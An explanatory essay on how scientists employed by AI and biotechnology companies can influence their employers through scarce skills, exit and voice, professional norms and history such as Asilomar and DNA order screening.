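# How scientists employed by companies can shape the direction of AI and biotechnology

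## Who are the scientists inside companies, and why might they matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people use intelligence for, such as translating a text or recognising a face. Biotechnology uses living cells and their parts to make medicines, crops and other products. Universities supplied many of the founding ideas in both fields, but companies now do a large part of the research, and the scientists who do it are their employees. One argument holds that these scientists can change what their companies build, and therefore which technologies everyone else lives with.

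An industry scientist is a researcher or research engineer who works for a private company rather than a university or a government. Research engineers build and run the software or equipment that experiments need, and in AI their work differs little from that of researchers. The direction of a technology means which capabilities people build, in what order, with what safeguards and for which uses.

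### How the job differs from a university post

A university professor has to find funding, but she picks her own questions, and her head of department will rarely order her to switch to a more profitable one. In a company, managers choose the problem or at least approve it. How much freedom they leave varies a great deal between companies and over time. For *History of Physicists in Industry* (Anderson and Butler, 2008), a team at the American Institute of Physics interviewed senior physicists and research managers at 15 large American companies, including IBM, Xerox and Bell Laboratories, between 2003 and 2007. The physicists described shorter time frames for research and changes in who paid for it. Some had moved from producing new knowledge to evaluating and acquiring other people's. The companies also had not agreed on how to organise research, and kept shifting between central laboratories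 with long horizons and short projects close to a product. The interviewees were physicists, mostly in mid or late career, and the interviews took place well before the present AI boom, so the details may not carry over. The instability probably does, because a company can withdraw the freedom it grants from one year to the next.

An employment contract normally gives the company the rights to whatever its scientists invent. Universities often claim patents as well, but an academic who moves to another university can usually continue the same line of research there. An industry scientist who resigns keeps their skills and general understanding of the field but leaves behind the code, data and unpublished results.

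The third difference is that industry scientists need their employer's permission to publish a finding, while professors can send theirs straight to a journal. This affects what outsiders get to read. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, appears to have made permission harder to get. The Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the newspaper's text, which mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a need to convince several staff members. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocks some papers altogether, including comparisons that put Google's Gemini models in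 a bad light. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. All three accounts rely on the same newspaper report and its unnamed sources, so they amount to a single piece of evidence, though a detailed one.

Published AI research has become more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences and found that 64% of the experimental papers in 2024 shared code and used open data, up from 11% in 2014. Meanwhile, the commercial models that people use have become harder to examine from outside. (A model is a program that acquires its abilities by training on data.) The *AI Index Report 2026*,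 an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted 95 notable new models in 2025 and found that the developers of 80 had not released the training code.

### How much of the research has moved into companies

By one count, companies build most notable AI models. Of the 95 models in the 2025 count, 87 (91.6%) came from companies, one from a university, five from collaborations between companies and universities, and two from elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation, picks the models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or heavy citation, so a modest university model that does one job well can easily be left out.

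The pattern is nearly reversed for papers. Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, while companies produced 11.5%, slightly less than government institutions, again by Stanford HAI's count.

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued that companies had come to dominate the three things modern AI research needs. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* lists these as computing power, large datasets and highly skilled researchers. Eastwood's *Study*, an account of the article for MIT's business school, reports that about 70% of people with a doctorate in AI went to work in private industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier. It also reports that companies built 96% of the largest models in a given year, and that those models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones.

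Computing power probably did most to open the gap. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to see what changed after 2012. That year a program trained on graphics chips won a well-known image recognition contest, and research turned sharply towards deep learning, a method that favours whoever has the most chips. Ahmed and Wahed used conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each group would have published without the turn. The largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than estimated, while universities in the middle of the world rankings published 14 fewer. The method assumes that AI conferences would otherwise have developed like the rest of computer science, which nobody can check, but the differences are large enough to survive some error. Ahmed and Wahed noted that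 the growth in company publishing was unusual, because other studies had found companies cutting back their scientific research.

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) compared a decade of AI papers and found that other researchers cite those with a company author significantly more often. Citations may overstate how good this work is, because a famous employer attracts readers as well as talent, but they do indicate whose work others follow.

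More recent figures are harder to interpret. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that companies funded 11% of papers at top AI conferences in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Stanford HAI counted 19 company-only papers among the hundred most cited AI publications of 2022, but only six among those of 2024. (The six evidently exclude papers companies wrote with others, since Google researchers contributed to seven of the 2024 hundred.) Yet *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the number of company-only preprints, papers posted online before peer review, roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024 and rose about another 20% in 2025. One explanation consistent with all these figures is that companies publish plenty but hold back what their rivals would most like to read. The reports about DeepMind suggest this, but the counts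 alone can't show whether it is right.

New AI researchers may be spreading out beyond companies again, though less than the drop in percentage suggests. In the United States and Canada, 77% of new AI PhDs went to companies in 2022 and 65% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's chapter on education. The number taking company jobs barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number hired by universities rose from 79 to 145.

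Biotechnology looks different from AI. In pharmaceuticals, where much of it is used, Eastwood reported a roughly even split between academic and company research. Thompson explained that universities can afford basic work, such as identifying what in the body a drug should act on, while companies have the money for clinical trials. He did not think AI research could be divided so easily, because new functions for a product like ChatGPT have to build on the whole existing model, which the company owns. The comparison dates from 2023 and covers only drugs, not crops or industrial products. If it still holds, many academics also know the underlying biology that a drug company's scientists study, but the company's own staff and the doctors it works with are the first to see how patients respond in a trial. Employees of a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI,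 Anthropic or Google) see nearly everything before outsiders do.

### Voice and exit

An employee who dislikes where the work is heading can try to change the organisation or leave it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the standard account of how dissatisfied members of any organisation can respond. For example, if the local school gets worse, a parent can complain to the governors or move the child to another school.

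Exit and voice affect each other. A complaint carries more weight when the governors believe the parent might leave. But if the parents who care most about teaching are also the first to go, the school loses the people who would have complained loudest, and it may keep getting worse with little protest. Hirschman thought loyalty mattered because it keeps people around long enough to argue. A scientist who speaks against a product in a review meeting uses voice, and one who resigns over it uses exit. Some do both by resigning and telling the public why.

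### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing matters as much as the choice between staying and leaving. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a trap now named after him. A new technology is easy to change because few people depend on it, but nobody yet knows enough about the harm it will do to say which change to make. By the time the harm is plain, factories, laws, habits and jobs have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

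In 1905, for example, a city could easily have restricted cars, but hardly anyone could have foreseen smog or suburbs without shops. By 1965 both problems were obvious, but millions of people lived where they could only get to work by car.

Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he advised people to favour technologies that they could easily correct once they had learned more. Scientists inside companies can help with the other half of the problem, ignorance of a technology's effects, because they work with it while it is still easy to change and before outsiders have seen it. How much this helps depends on the kind of danger. A researcher can find out in the laboratory that a model gives usable instructions for making a poison, or that an engineered microbe survives outside its tank, but she cannot find out there what ten million teenagers will do with a chatbot.

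### The argument in four claims

Industry scientists may have influence partly because their employers make many of the decisions that set a technology's direction. Companies build nine in ten of the notable AI models, and they choose the training data, the tests the models must pass and who may use them. Developers offered access to 45 of the 95 models of 2025 through a programming interface, which keeps the model on a company's computers and lets the company cut off a customer. Companies also influence academic research. Ahmed, quoted by Eastwood, worried that when companies set the benchmarks, the standard tests the field uses to measure progress, young researchers follow the companies' lead "instead of thinking about things differently". The main objection is that customers, investors, competitors and governments set narrow limits on what companies can afford to build.

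The argument also depends on a second claim, that some of these early decisions are hard to reverse. A company that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. A biotechnology company cannot easily recall an organism that reproduces in the wild. Most lock-in is more gradual and happens as Collingridge described, with a technology becoming harder to change as other people build on it. Sceptics answer that truly irreversible steps are rare, and that companies routinely redesign their products when the law or the market gives them a reason.

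The third claim, the first to concern the scientists, is that they learn of dangers early and are hard to replace. The person who runs an experiment sees the result before the manager does, and long before regulators or journalists, who may never see it if the company keeps its research private. Knowledge alone would give a scientist little influence over an employer who could quickly hire someone else, but few people can do this work. One objection is that large projects divide the work among hundreds of people, so few of them see the whole danger and the company can do without almost any one of them.

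All of that could be true of scientists who cared only about their pay, and then their position would make no difference to the rest of society. The fourth claim is therefore that some of them will use their position for ends other than profit, such as preventing harm, keeping to the standards of their profession, or seeing the technology serve people who cannot pay much for it. The claim does not depend on the majority, whose attitudes vary. The objection is that companies hire people who already share their aims and then pay them partly in stock, so the scientists best placed to object may be the least inclined to.

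## Why would a company give way to its scientists?

A scientist has bargaining power when her departure would hurt the company more than it would hurt her. Suppose a company is halfway through training a model, and only one engineer understands why the earlier attempts failed. If she resigns, the company may waste months of work, while she could start a similar job in a few weeks. Her manager will think hard before refusing her, whether she wants a pay rise or another month of safety tests. If ten colleagues know what she knows, or nobody else would hire her, her manager has much less reason to agree.

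### Why some scientists are hard to replace

Very few people have trained a large AI model. 이귀전's *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, cites the recruiter Aaron Sines, who thinks that 1,000 people worldwide, or 2,000 at most, can both build a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that supports many products) and get it into use. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, cites a headhunter who counts about 200 people in China who could lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Both numbers may be too low, because recruiters do better business when companies believe talent is scarce. But they are consistent with the size of a 2024 list of core researchers that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, wanted to pursue. A ByteDance staff member told the Chinese site's reporters that the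 list had a few hundred names.

The supply of AI researchers grows slowly. Ahmed and Jia (2024) point out in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* that a doctorate takes five or six years. Only a small group of academics worked on deep learning before 2012. Even new PhDs lack the experience companies want most, which is training a model at full scale, because only a few employers own enough chips to do it.

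Published research can't replace the knowledge of the people who did it. Researchers call the choices behind a model its recipe: how big to make it, how to mix the training data, what to change when training goes wrong. A paper describes the recipe that worked. It seldom lists the data the team threw out or the experiments that failed, but the people who ran them remember. One full training experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan (10 million yuan is about $1.4 million), so a company saves a lot by hiring someone who has already learned elsewhere what doesn't work. In 2024 ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had led work at Alibaba on models that handle images as well as text, for more than 10 million yuan a year. The Chinese reporters credit him with quick progress at ByteDance and with the groundwork for Seedance, its successful video generator.

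But each such move also makes the knowledge less scarce. Once a researcher has taken a recipe to a second company, a third can get it from either. Some candidates even describe their team's methods in job interviews at rival companies.

Scientists with scarce skills have more power over their employer when other companies want to hire them, as is the case in AI. In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, personally contacted researchers to recruit them for a new laboratory. Meta reportedly offered Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's foundation model team, more than $200 million over several years, and he accepted. About a dozen important researchers and engineers left Apple's AI organisation that year, when Pang's team had only 50 to 60 people. Meta also hired several researchers from OpenAI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told his staff that it felt as if someone had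 broken into their home and stolen something, and that he and other executives were talking day and night to people with offers and revising pay. Outside offers therefore strengthened the position of even the researchers who stayed, at least over pay.

### What they want besides money

Higher pay will not settle every threat to leave, because many scientists also want other things, such as recognition from other scientists. Chris Nicholson, head of the deep learning company Skymind, said in 2017 that a recruiter who offered AI researchers plenty of money but no recognition from their peers would not get far. Ahmed and Jia cite an account of how the drug company Merck attracted researchers by letting them pursue projects that were not always the most profitable.

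In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern examined job offers to postdoctoral biologists, who work in temporary research posts after finishing a doctorate. He wanted to know whether employers who let scientists take part in open science, above all by publishing, paid less. Comparing offers made to different people can mislead, because the best scientists tend to get better offers in every respect. Suppose Anna is offered $90,000 by a company that lets her publish and $100,000 by one that doesn't, while Ben, a weaker candidate, is offered $70,000 and $80,000. Somebody who saw only Anna's first offer and Ben's second would conclude that jobs with publishing pay more, even though each of them would give up $10,000 for the right to publish.

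Stern accounted for differences in ability by studying biologists who had several job offers and comparing the offers each person received. The jobs with more scientific freedom paid less. This held when he excluded universities, so low academic salaries weren't the only cause. The pattern didn't hold up without comparing offers to the same person, as one would expect if ability hides the trade-off. But this means the finding rests on people with more than one offer, who are probably better than average.

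Averages also hide how much scientists differ. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists to find out how much extra pay they would want for an industry research job that restricted publishing. The answers varied widely, and some respondents would have given up publishing for nothing. Those who valued papers mainly as a way to get their next job wanted less compensation than those who valued them as a contribution to knowledge. Abler and better-trained scientists wanted more. People may not act on their survey answers when offered a real contract, but the results suggest that secrecy costs a company most when it hires the scientists it most wants.

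Trading firms that use mathematics to predict markets now compete with AI companies for the same graduates, and they also have to make up for the secrecy of their work. They typically pay new machine learning PhDs $450,000 to $650,000 in the first year, according to The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs*. Charles Martinez, who recruits for one of them, G-Research, admits that a friend at OpenAI can talk about his work while a trader can't. The firms have responded by funding doctoral students and setting up laboratories with some of the freedom of a university.

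A company can fairly easily let its scientists publish. Publishing advances the scientist's career, and it may also benefit the company, because scientists who publish hear sooner what others have discovered. Delaying a product or turning down a customer at a scientist's request would cost the company more, and Stern's evidence on biologists doesn't show whether it would agree.

### Do companies that need AI scientists promise more?

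Nur Ahmed and Nan Jia studied whether scarce scientists can get this second kind of concession. They looked at the principles companies publish for responsible AI, which is work inside companies on fairness, privacy, transparency and the social effects of AI. In these principles, companies promise to respect privacy, avoid bias and so on. Managers have reasons not to make such promises, because keeping them can slow a launch or rule out a contract. Ahmed and Jia argued that companies make them anyway when they badly need AI scientists, many of whom care about these issues.

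The sample began with 1,826 firms that held at least one American AI patent. Adding firms that had placed at least five AI job advertisements in 2019 brought it to 8,734. Six research assistants searched the web for each firm's principles and dated them using an archive of old web pages. They accepted only official statements in English, and found them at 125 firms. The statements were very similar, and their main themes were privacy, transparency, fairness and bias.

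Ahmed and Jia measured each firm's demand for AI scientists by counting its advertisements for AI jobs that required a PhD, using a database of more than 200 million American job postings. They took the logarithm of the count and averaged it over three years. After allowing for the firm's industry, number of employees, revenue, research spending and patents, they found that a one-unit increase in this measure was associated with 22% higher odds of having principles.

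A 22% increase in the odds is a smaller change than it sounds. Odds are the number of firms with principles divided by the number without, so 125 firms out of 8,734 gives odds of 125 to 8,609. Raising those odds by 22% moves the share of firms with principles from 1.4% to about 1.7%. But the regression covered only 496 firms. The summary statistics describe 1,828, evidently the patent holders, of which 4.65% had principles, and research spending was available for just 496 of these. Ahmed and Jia don't report how many of the 496 had principles, but it can't be more than the 85 or so in the larger group, which would be 17% of the 496.

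| Firms | Share with principles | Share if the odds rise by 22% |
|---|---|---|
| All 8,734 on the list | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| The 1,828 in the summary statistics | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| The 496 in the regression, at most | 17.1% | 20.2% |

In the last row, which is the most generous reading, the difference is three percentage points. The estimate is also imprecise. Its p-value of 0.004 makes chance an unlikely explanation, but working back from that value gives a plausible range of about 7% to 40% higher odds.

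The unit of demand is also unclear. The values look more like the sum of three yearly logarithms than their average. The highest is 17.1, which as an ordinary natural logarithm would mean that one firm had advertised more than 27 million AI jobs for PhDs. If the values are sums, one unit is about 40% more advertisements in each of the three years, rather than about 2.7 times as many, and the effect of a firm's doubling its recruitment would be larger than one would infer from the 22% figure.

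Other results fit the bargaining explanation. Demand for deep learning scientists, the scarcest group, had about the same effect as demand for AI scientists overall, while demand for other AI scientists had no clear effect. The number of AI patents made no difference either. Ahmed and Jia took this to mean that researchers push for principles, rather than the inventors who turn research into products. The patent result is weaker than it looks, because the firms in the comparison all seem to have had at least one AI patent.

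Contact with universities, where most research on responsible AI takes place, was also associated with having principles. A one-unit increase in joint papers with academics was associated with 28% higher odds of having them. Hiring from departments that did more responsible AI research was associated with 19% higher odds, though that result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.083).

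None of this proves that scientists caused the promises. A firm that does a lot of AI research may learn about the dangers for itself, or may attract more journalists and regulators. Ahmed and Jia accounted for each firm's own AI research and found that demand for deep learning scientists still mattered, while the research didn't. That helps, but their study was observational, so something they didn't measure could drive both hiring and principles. The 496 firms are also an odd group for judging frontier AI companies. They come from a financial database that mainly covers companies listed on a stock exchange, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have been left out.

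A company may not follow the principles it publishes. Companies can easily copy each other's texts, which might explain why the texts are so similar. Ahmed and Jia mention that many firms cut their AI ethics teams during layoffs. Where such teams exist, their effect depends on their part in everyday decisions. Ahmed and Jia's study, a draft from January 2024, gives modest evidence that companies short of AI scientists are more willing to say what those scientists want to hear.

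### Pay and influence in late 2026

The highest-paying AI companies have since paid well above anything in Ahmed and Jia's data. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, for the news site Axios, that by October 2026 the most sought-after researchers had received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Some individual figures are doubtful. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta called that misleading, and Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved to Meta, said he had received no such bonus.

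Chinese accounts of top pay differ as well. In the financial news site's article, a few people at each company earn over 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million), and another 10 to 20 at each large company earn over 10 million. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts elite pay at 20 million yuan. Both articles rely heavily on recruiters as sources. According to both, researchers move often. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's foundation model team in a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent.

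Salaries this high make more sense when compared with the cost of computing. Training a frontier model can cost over $100 million, and one researcher who improves the method may save tens of millions. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that companies set a researcher's pay by what they would lose if a rival hired him. On that view, pay is a fair measure of what a company has at stake when it bargains with a researcher.

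Curi's claim is that this power now reaches company policy. She describes a small group of elite researchers with "enormous leverage over their employers", who criticise strategy in public and get away with it. An investor in OpenAI told her that heads of AI companies have to put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. OpenAI staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some state laws. OpenAI's account is that its positions follow from what it sees in its own technology and how fast that is advancing. Curi's sources also point out that politicians and the public had turned against the industry by then, so executives had other reasons to change course. With both pressures pushing the same way, it is hard to know how much the researchers added. (Concessions won by groups of staff have a section of their own.)

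Anthropic, at least, treats the loss of its scientists as a danger to the business. When it applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it listed a possible failure to keep key staff among the risks to investors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This is weak evidence on its own, because companies list nearly everything in such documents, and this one had 93 pages of risks. The shares may give staff more formal power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the same document, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to help govern it. However, the employees would need the founders' support, so this does little for an employee who disagrees with the founders.

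### What weakens a scientist's hand

AI companies pay their scientists partly in shares that usually vest, meaning that employees receive them in instalments over several years. Scientists who resign early lose the remaining shares, and a salary elsewhere may not make up for the loss. This weakens their bargaining position, because leaving is more expensive for them. According to Curi, the most elite researchers have negotiated easier vesting terms, so the shares probably discourage ordinary staff from leaving more than elite researchers.

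The shares may also be worth less than they look. 宁明亮 points out that a private company's latest investors set the paper value of its options, but employees can't spend that value until somebody pays real money for them. Sometimes a large company hires a start-up's leaders and leaves the start-up behind, and ordinary employees may get nothing for their options. Employees who have waited years for the money may keep quiet a little longer.

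A company can replace even very good researchers one at a time. According to a count cited by 宁明亮, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Losing that many is expensive, but Meta ended up with almost as many as it began with. When Pang left Apple, the company promoted a colleague, Zhifeng Chen, and reorganised the team so that most researchers no longer reported to a single person.

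A company is in more trouble if many leave together. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes this case in a post urging AI staff to organise: companies may legally hire replacements for strikers, but would struggle to find dozens of frontier researchers at once. The author thinks that a dozen top researchers threatening to walk out could bring any AI company to the table. The example is hypothetical, and the dozen would first have to agree with each other. OpenAI showed in October that it would part with a few people when it dismissed three employees whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. (Astral Codex Ten believes the accusation was false.)

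Most people who work with AI are not in this position. In the autumn of 2026, the American technology industry was laying off thousands of workers while AI companies bid for a few. *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports a survey by the pay data company Payscale in which 56% of workers thought they deserved more pay for learning AI skills and only 16% had received it. Their employers evidently expected most of them to stay without a raise.

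Scientists in other fields can't assume they have the same leverage. Ahmed and Jia reason that employers give way to people they can't easily replace, and their results were clear only for the scarcest kind of AI scientist. A drug company may have plenty of candidates for a biologist's job, since many academics know the same biology. The biologists in Stern's study got freedom by accepting lower pay, rather than by forcing their employers to give something up.

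The AI researchers' advantage also depends on how much money their employers have. The four largest cloud computing companies planned to spend over $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, and 宁明亮 expects salaries to fall if that spending stops growing. In China the number of potential employers is already shrinking. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen companies there can still afford heavy pre-training, so a researcher who specialises in it has fewer companies to threaten to leave for.

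AI itself may end the shortage. Anthropic told investors that its models now contribute to its own research and development. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to build better AI, which is usually called recursive self-improvement. He notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that AI couldn't yet do this, though Anthropic had warned that it might come sooner than people are ready for. Because Anthropic is selling shares, it has an interest in telling investors that its product will soon do expensive work, but it also listed this prospect as a risk, because the models might improve too fast for it to test them properly.

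The effect of automation on scientists' bargaining power would depend on which work it takes over first. If AI systems write the code and run the experiments while people still choose what to try, the few who choose well could become more valuable, since each would direct far more work. Once the systems can also choose well, a company loses little when anyone resigns, and a strike might hardly slow it down. Companies that worry about resignations or strikes also have another reason to automate.

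Astral Codex Ten's author expects recursive self-improvement to start making AI researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, and urges them to act quickly because they may never have this much leverage again. That date is a guess, and people have often misjudged how soon machines would replace a profession. The advice still makes sense if the date is off by several years, because a company that no longer needs its researchers can ignore a promise that only they could enforce. Outside evaluators or a law could still hold the company to its promise after the researchers leave.

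## Do scientists in companies think the consequences are their job?

A researcher who is hard to replace could bargain for safer products as well as for pay, but she will do so only if she thinks the technology's effects are her concern. Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, interviewed fifteen people who worked on AI or biotechnology in companies, universities and civil society organisations. They asked about global catastrophic risks, dangers that could kill people and damage civilisation worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic.

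The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered each person's background, their views on the risks, how well the risks were being managed, and who should do more to manage them. About half the interviewees worked on AI and the others on pathogen-related biotechnology. More than a third were at the top of their field. Nathan and Hyams labelled passages in the transcripts, revised the labels as they reread, and grouped them into four themes.

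They call the most striking theme the engineering mindset, an overriding interest in how things work and in building them. One senior AI researcher found policy boring and distressing, and wished he "could just not think about that stuff at all". An epidemiologist agreed that governance needed to happen but left it to people with a passion for it. Neither denied that the consequences mattered, but both treated an interest in them as a personal taste.

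The second theme is self-government. Interviewees assumed that experts must help govern their own field, because few other people understand it. One AI expert worried that this would put "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop". A biologist complained that his field couldn't get anyone else to govern it. Interviewees nearly always took self-government to mean government by scientists, and they rarely mentioned the public, who would live with the results.

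The third theme was incentives, and they mostly talked about money and careers. Several pointed out that technical work pays best, so the best problem-solvers do that and leave the political problems alone. Nathan and Hyams suspect this explanation also excuses scientists, because it puts the cause of bad practice outside the profession.

Interviewees brought up moral norms, the fourth theme, less readily. One biologist preferred to win reforms by showing people what they would gain, and said he wasn't trying to convince anybody. When questioned, he conceded that experience had convinced him. A few interviewees mentioned effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can, because its followers tended to keep working on governance when others lost interest.

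### Worried people in the wrong place

Many interviewees had detailed opinions on policy, but often about a neighbouring field. A researcher used to the norms of DNA synthesis was "amazed" that protein design had none. A computer scientist said that AI developers knew somebody would have to build institutions to control their work, but thought that was somebody else's job. Nathan and Hyams call this pattern Collingridge misalignment, after the Collingridge dilemma that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its harms. The people who could change a technology early disregard their influence, while those who worry about it work in neighbouring fields and can't change it directly.

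The interviewees also tended to present themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues. Perhaps scientists care more than they admit to one another, so each wrongly believes she is alone. Or perhaps the colleagues really are indifferent, and the study attracted the few scientists who aren't. Nathan and Hyams don't choose between these explanations. If the first is right, a few people speaking up could quickly change a laboratory's habits, because their colleagues already agree with them.

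Fifteen interviews can show that a pattern exists, but not how common it is. Nathan and Hyams recruited people through their own contacts, asked those people to suggest others, and then filled gaps in seniority, gender and location. Four fifths of the interviewees worked in the United States and the rest in the European Union, so the study doesn't cover China. It also didn't compare company staff with academics. The journal received the manuscript in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. At that time, it was easier for an AI researcher to regard catastrophe as remote.

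### What surveys add

In *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) surveyed US researchers who had published on AI and compared their views with the public's. The scientists saw about as much risk in AI as the public did, but more benefit. So ignorance of the dangers probably doesn't explain why many of them stay out of policy.

Bao also asked the scientists how likely they were to use social science findings in developing AI, and how likely most AI scientists were to do so. Their answers about themselves depended on what they thought of social science and of working with other disciplines, while their answers about most AI scientists depended on how risky or beneficial they thought AI was. Like the interviewees who saw themselves as exceptions, they seemed to judge themselves and their colleagues on different grounds.

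A more recent survey suggests that AI researchers accept duties for developers more readily than government rules. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers only the possibility that AI systems might come to have experiences of their own, and about 250 researchers answered each question. On a scale where zero is neutral and positive numbers mean agreement, they averaged 0.79 on whether developers should put safeguards in place now and −0.09 on whether governments should pass regulation now, which is too close to zero to show a lean either way. On average, they disagreed with a government ban (−0.91) and with the idea that developers should never build such systems (−0.70). Researchers may answer differently about dangers they find more plausible, such as cyberattacks.

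People who build AI disagree about what responsibility a developer has. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study, one participant described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with responsibility spread across all of them. Others said the engineers and data scientists are responsible, because only they know how the system works. Another participant recalled an ethics committee at a large international organisation where people refused to say who was responsible, which got in the way of progress.

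Surveys like Bao's find scientists through their publications, so they are more likely to miss researchers whose frontier AI employers keep their best work secret. The results are therefore least informative about the people with the most direct control over the technology.

### What makes a professional norm stick

A professional norm is a shared expectation about how members of a profession should act, and colleagues enforce it mainly by approving or disapproving. This works when colleagues can see what a scientist does and their opinion affects her next job. Company secrecy makes her work harder to see. In a small field where people know each other, her colleagues' opinion has a strong effect on her next job, as long as the employer shares their expectations.

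Some professions require a licence, which protects members who refuse to do something unsafe from being replaced by someone more willing. If a manager tells a civil engineer to approve an unsafe bridge, she can refuse because the state could take away her licence, and any licensed engineer hired instead would run the same risk. An AI researcher who refuses to skip a safety test has no such protection, because the manager can ask someone else who has no licence to lose.

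Funders can also enforce a norm. In 2011 researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets, and biologists disagreed sharply about whether anyone should do such experiments. The United States paused funding for this kind of work in 2014 and later lifted the pause. A policy of July 2026 bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that could make a pathogen more harmful. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* reports that an institution that breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and that institutions must monitor some of their privately funded research. The threat of losing federal funding doesn't affect companies that take none. Industry paid for 65% of American research and development in 2013, according to de Melo-Martín and Intemann's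 *Socially Responsible Science*.

The philosophers of science De Melo-Martín and Intemann give another reason why many norms have little effect. People often call for "socially responsible science" without saying who has the duty, to whom they owe it, what it involves and how binding it is. Everyone can then agree with the call and carry on as before. A specific duty, such as one requiring DNA suppliers to check who their customers are, is much harder to accept and then ignore.

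Scientists sometimes ignore specific rules too. Nathan and Hyams cite research by the sociologists Laurel Smith-Doerr and Itai Vardi, who found that chemists in universities and companies distanced themselves from their formal ethics rules, often by joking about them.

### Asilomar and the companies

Biology has the best-known case of scientists restraining themselves. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they understood the dangers better. About 150 people, most of them academic biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments likely to be more dangerous. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on that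 approach. A university that broke them could lose its grants.

The guidelines didn't bind companies that lived on private money. Congress considered bills that would have covered them but passed none, and NIH invited companies to submit their plans voluntarily. Some did. The guidelines limited bacterial cultures to ten litres without special permission, and Eli Lilly, which planned to make human insulin in bacteria, applied to exceed the limit. But Lilly also needed the government's approval to sell the insulin, so it had a strong commercial reason to stay on good terms with regulators. Its partner Genentech built its insulin genes chemically, and the guidelines restricted these much less than genes copied from human cells. (Chemical synthesis had technical advantages as well, so the rules may not have decided the choice.)

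No federal inspector checked company laboratories against the guidelines, so it is hard to know how fully the other companies complied. Some local governments required compliance. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones.

The scientists Nathan and Hyams interviewed thought an agreement like Asilomar's was unlikely today. One believed biologists had learned the wrong lesson from it. Recombinant DNA turned out to be quite safe, and the community, he said, walked away thinking "there was nothing to worry about".

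### Why DNA companies began to check their orders

Unlike at Asilomar, where academics led the way, companies took the lead on synthetic DNA. Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook in New York used published sequence data and commercially available pieces of DNA to make a working poliovirus without starting from a live virus.

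*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was among the first companies to check orders for dangerous sequences. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the company tested software that compared orders with the genomes of pathogens on the government's control list, though no law required this.

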